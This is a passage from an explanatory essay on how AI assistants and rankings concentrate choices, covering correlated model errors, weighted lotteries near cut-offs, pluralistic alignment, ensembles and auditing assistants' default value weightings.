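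Most of the business school administrators thought the rankings had both good and bad effects, while most law school administrators thought they did more harm than good. Sauder and Espeland attribute part of this difference to the number of rankings, but acknowledge that business school deans may just be more comfortable with market measures. It isn't possible to separate these two explanations with thirty interviews.

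More rankings also mean more work for schools. Some administrators estimated that they supplied information to 20 to 40 publications. Schools can also choose which results to advertise. Luca and Smith examined the rankings that 240 business schools displayed on their websites, and noted that such schools have an incentive to disclose them strategically.

New rankings may not have better weights. Sag (2024), in *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, argues that the rivals to U.S. News use better data but make other arbitrary choices. Sauder and Espeland worry that more rankings would strengthen the idea that ranking is the proper way to hold schools accountable.

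Another approach is to rank different kinds of schools separately. U.S. News does this for liberal arts colleges and research universities, and Sauder and Espeland say it puts less pressure on a college to compromise its mission, as long as the mission fits the magazine's categories. The magazine has no separate category for law schools that train public defenders.

### Several models instead of one

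People can already choose between several assistants, but this keeps one weighting from dominating only if the assistants differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Correlation limits what a second or third opinion can add. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of one forecaster's error variance:

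(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Averaging the answers of three models with a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85% of the variance, compared with 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2, so someone who consults all three models learns only slightly more than someone who consults one.

Voting has the same weakness. In a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

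Combining models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

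If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the second model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than a less correlated one.

Their results from 15 open models were similar. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

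Better models will not necessarily be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These tests all had correct answers, and models may differ more on questions of value. In the hotel experiment, for example, they agreed on the top priority but not on what it was worth. When assistants disagree about which job to take, the second opinion is useful because it shows the user that the answer depends on how the factors are weighted. People who consult only one assistant lose most of that benefit.

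### Random choices between close options

Randomizing some decisions can spread out results that a shared ranking would concentrate. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires randomization when there aren't enough places for everyone who deserves one. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who thought it implausible that someone with only a slightly weaker claim than another person should have no chance. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives that person a chance.

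A lottery can also deny something to the person who clearly should have it. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised this objection to Broome. Jain and colleagues illustrate it with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient.

They propose randomising only near the cut-off. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 places. The 25 strongest applicants get places outright, and the next 50 enter a weighted lottery for the other 25. In one simulation, a lottery of this kind lowered the expected benefit by about 2%. With three or more deciders, it also produced a drop of over 20% in the share of people whom all of them rejected.

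Each decider has to make its own random draw. An applicant with a 50% chance at each of three employers has a 12.5% chance of being rejected by all three if the draws are independent, but a 50% chance if the employers share one draw.

Lotteries reduce the benefit only slightly, partly because rankings are often rough. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Of the quarter of people with the highest predictions, only 63% did. Allocating half of the places by lottery near the cut-off reduced the benefit by 0.8%. They also trained 11 versions of a model on random samples of the data, gave places to the people whom all 11 picked, and held a lottery among those whom only some picked. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of places by lottery and reduced the benefit by 0.2%.

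Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness calls for a lottery when claims are unequal. They point out that Broome doesn't argue for this and says only that he finds it plausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the places to the people with the strongest claims. Jain and colleagues themselves exclude criminal trials, where a court has to judge each defendant separately rather than compare them with each other.

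Advice differs from allocation because users ask what is best for them, not what would be fairest overall. Recommending an option at random is easy to defend when the options are equally good for the user, like the two courses in the earlier congestion example. The two jobs look close only under the assistant's default weight, so an assistant needs to know a user's priorities before treating two options as a tie.

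Some variation also helps later users by producing evidence about overlooked options. Hedden and Raghavan describe algorithms that give a bonus to options whose value is uncertain. In a study they cite, using hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse set of candidates than algorithms that picked those with the best estimates. But few people would knowingly buy a car that is probably second best so that future buyers can learn from it.

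### Training a model to reflect a spread of values

Preference training can turn a 60% majority among raters into nearly unanimous advice. Developers could try to make a model's answers reflect the whole spread of people's values, an approach known as pluralistic alignment. In the earlier calculation, a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 1) kept the raters' 60–40 split. But the same penalty also limits how much training can improve everything else, such as accuracy. A more targeted method would record what different groups of raters prefer and train the model to match the distribution of those preferences.

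Matching the distribution restores variety across the population, but it does not give each person suitable advice. In the job example, 44% of people are better off with job A. If the assistant recommends A in a random 44% of conversations, A's overall share returns to 44%, but about 15% of all users still end up in the job that their own weights ranked lower. A researcher who looked only at the overall shares would miss these mismatches. The 15% rate is barely better than the 17% when the assistant recommends A to everyone, and slightly worse than the 13% when it recommends B to everyone.

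A model can also reflect different values within one answer by explaining what kind of person each job would suit. OpenAI's published rules for its models already favour this on contested questions. Readers then have to do more of the weighing themselves, and an agent that must book one room cannot use this method.

### Combining models into an ensemble

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into a single answer, often by averaging. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms that hired from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's value. The firms hired the best people when they averaged all their separate estimates. They did slightly worse when each firm relied on its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single estimate. Averaging 25 independent estimates makes the typical error a fifth as large.

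All the firms then have the same ranking, so the ensemble is still a monoculture. It makes fewer mistakes about candidates, but anyone it underrates is underrated at every firm. It may also be expensive, because somebody has to collect all the information the separate firms would have gathered. And where models share most of their errors, as in the forecasting test, averaging improves accuracy only slightly.

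Averaging is harder to justify for values, because there is no error to cancel. Suppose three assistants put weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on growth, so that the first two recommend job B and the third recommends job A. Their average weight is 0.567, just above the threshold of 0.556, so the ensemble recommends A to everyone. A majority vote would recommend B to everyone. Either way, users never learn that the assistants disagreed, and knowing that would have been more useful to them than the recommendation.

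### Auditing weights before release and after updates

Developers can correct an accidental leaning only if they know about it. They could run tests like the hotel, shopping and Reddit experiments before releasing a model, and repeat them after every update because updates can change the defaults. Google's official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, favoured different products from the preview.

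A useful audit would reword the questions, reverse the order of the options and compare languages, since each of these has changed models' choices in experiments. It would also include ordinary requests for advice and record how often the model asks about the user's priorities before recommending anything. If each test needs almost 400 answers, as in the earlier example of a college's new web page, an audit of ten subjects in six languages would need about 24,000 answers per version, which a large developer can easily afford.

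An auditor can find some faults without knowing the right weights. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so counting these contradictions gives a minimum number of errors without an answer key. An auditor could describe a user and ask whether job A is better than job B, then ask separately whether B is better than A. If the model agrees both times, its advice is unreliable, whichever job is better. But a model that consistently favours growth would pass this test, just as a model that consistently reverses the truth passes theirs.

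To judge a consistent leaning, an auditor needs to compare it with what users want. One simple measure is the share of people who would have chosen differently by their own weights if they had followed the assistant's default. In the job example, this is 56% for an assistant with a weight of 0.6 and 44% for one with 0.55, though the measure doesn't show which weight is correct. Developers might train a model to pass a test they know in advance, so an outside auditor would have to keep some questions secret.

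### Which remedy suits which choice

When places are scarce, an assistant can reduce crowding by telling people about capacity and by choosing at random between close options, separately for each person. Giving everyone a more accurate ranking could make the crowding worse. The assistant also needs to be open about why it suggests an option. A student might accept a less crowded course that suits them equally well, but would reasonably object to a worse one suggested to benefit other applicants.

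When a decision depends mainly on the user's personal values, the assistant should ask about them and explain clearly what would change its recommendation. Giving random advice or averaging different weightings is a poor substitute, because neither uses any information about the person. If the user does not want to answer questions, the assistant can still describe the trade-off and leave the choice open.

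Variety has little value in itself when a question has a correct answer. Nobody benefits if an assistant gives some students the wrong graduation rate. Combining models can help if their errors are independent enough, but the results on Colombian law suggest that developers will gain more from improving individual models and grounding answers in reliable source documents.

Choosing a college involves all of these problems. An assistant could look up graduation rates and costs in reliable sources, ask what the student cares about, and show which priority would change the order. It could then randomize the order of any colleges that are still practically tied, which would not affect a student with a clear favourite.
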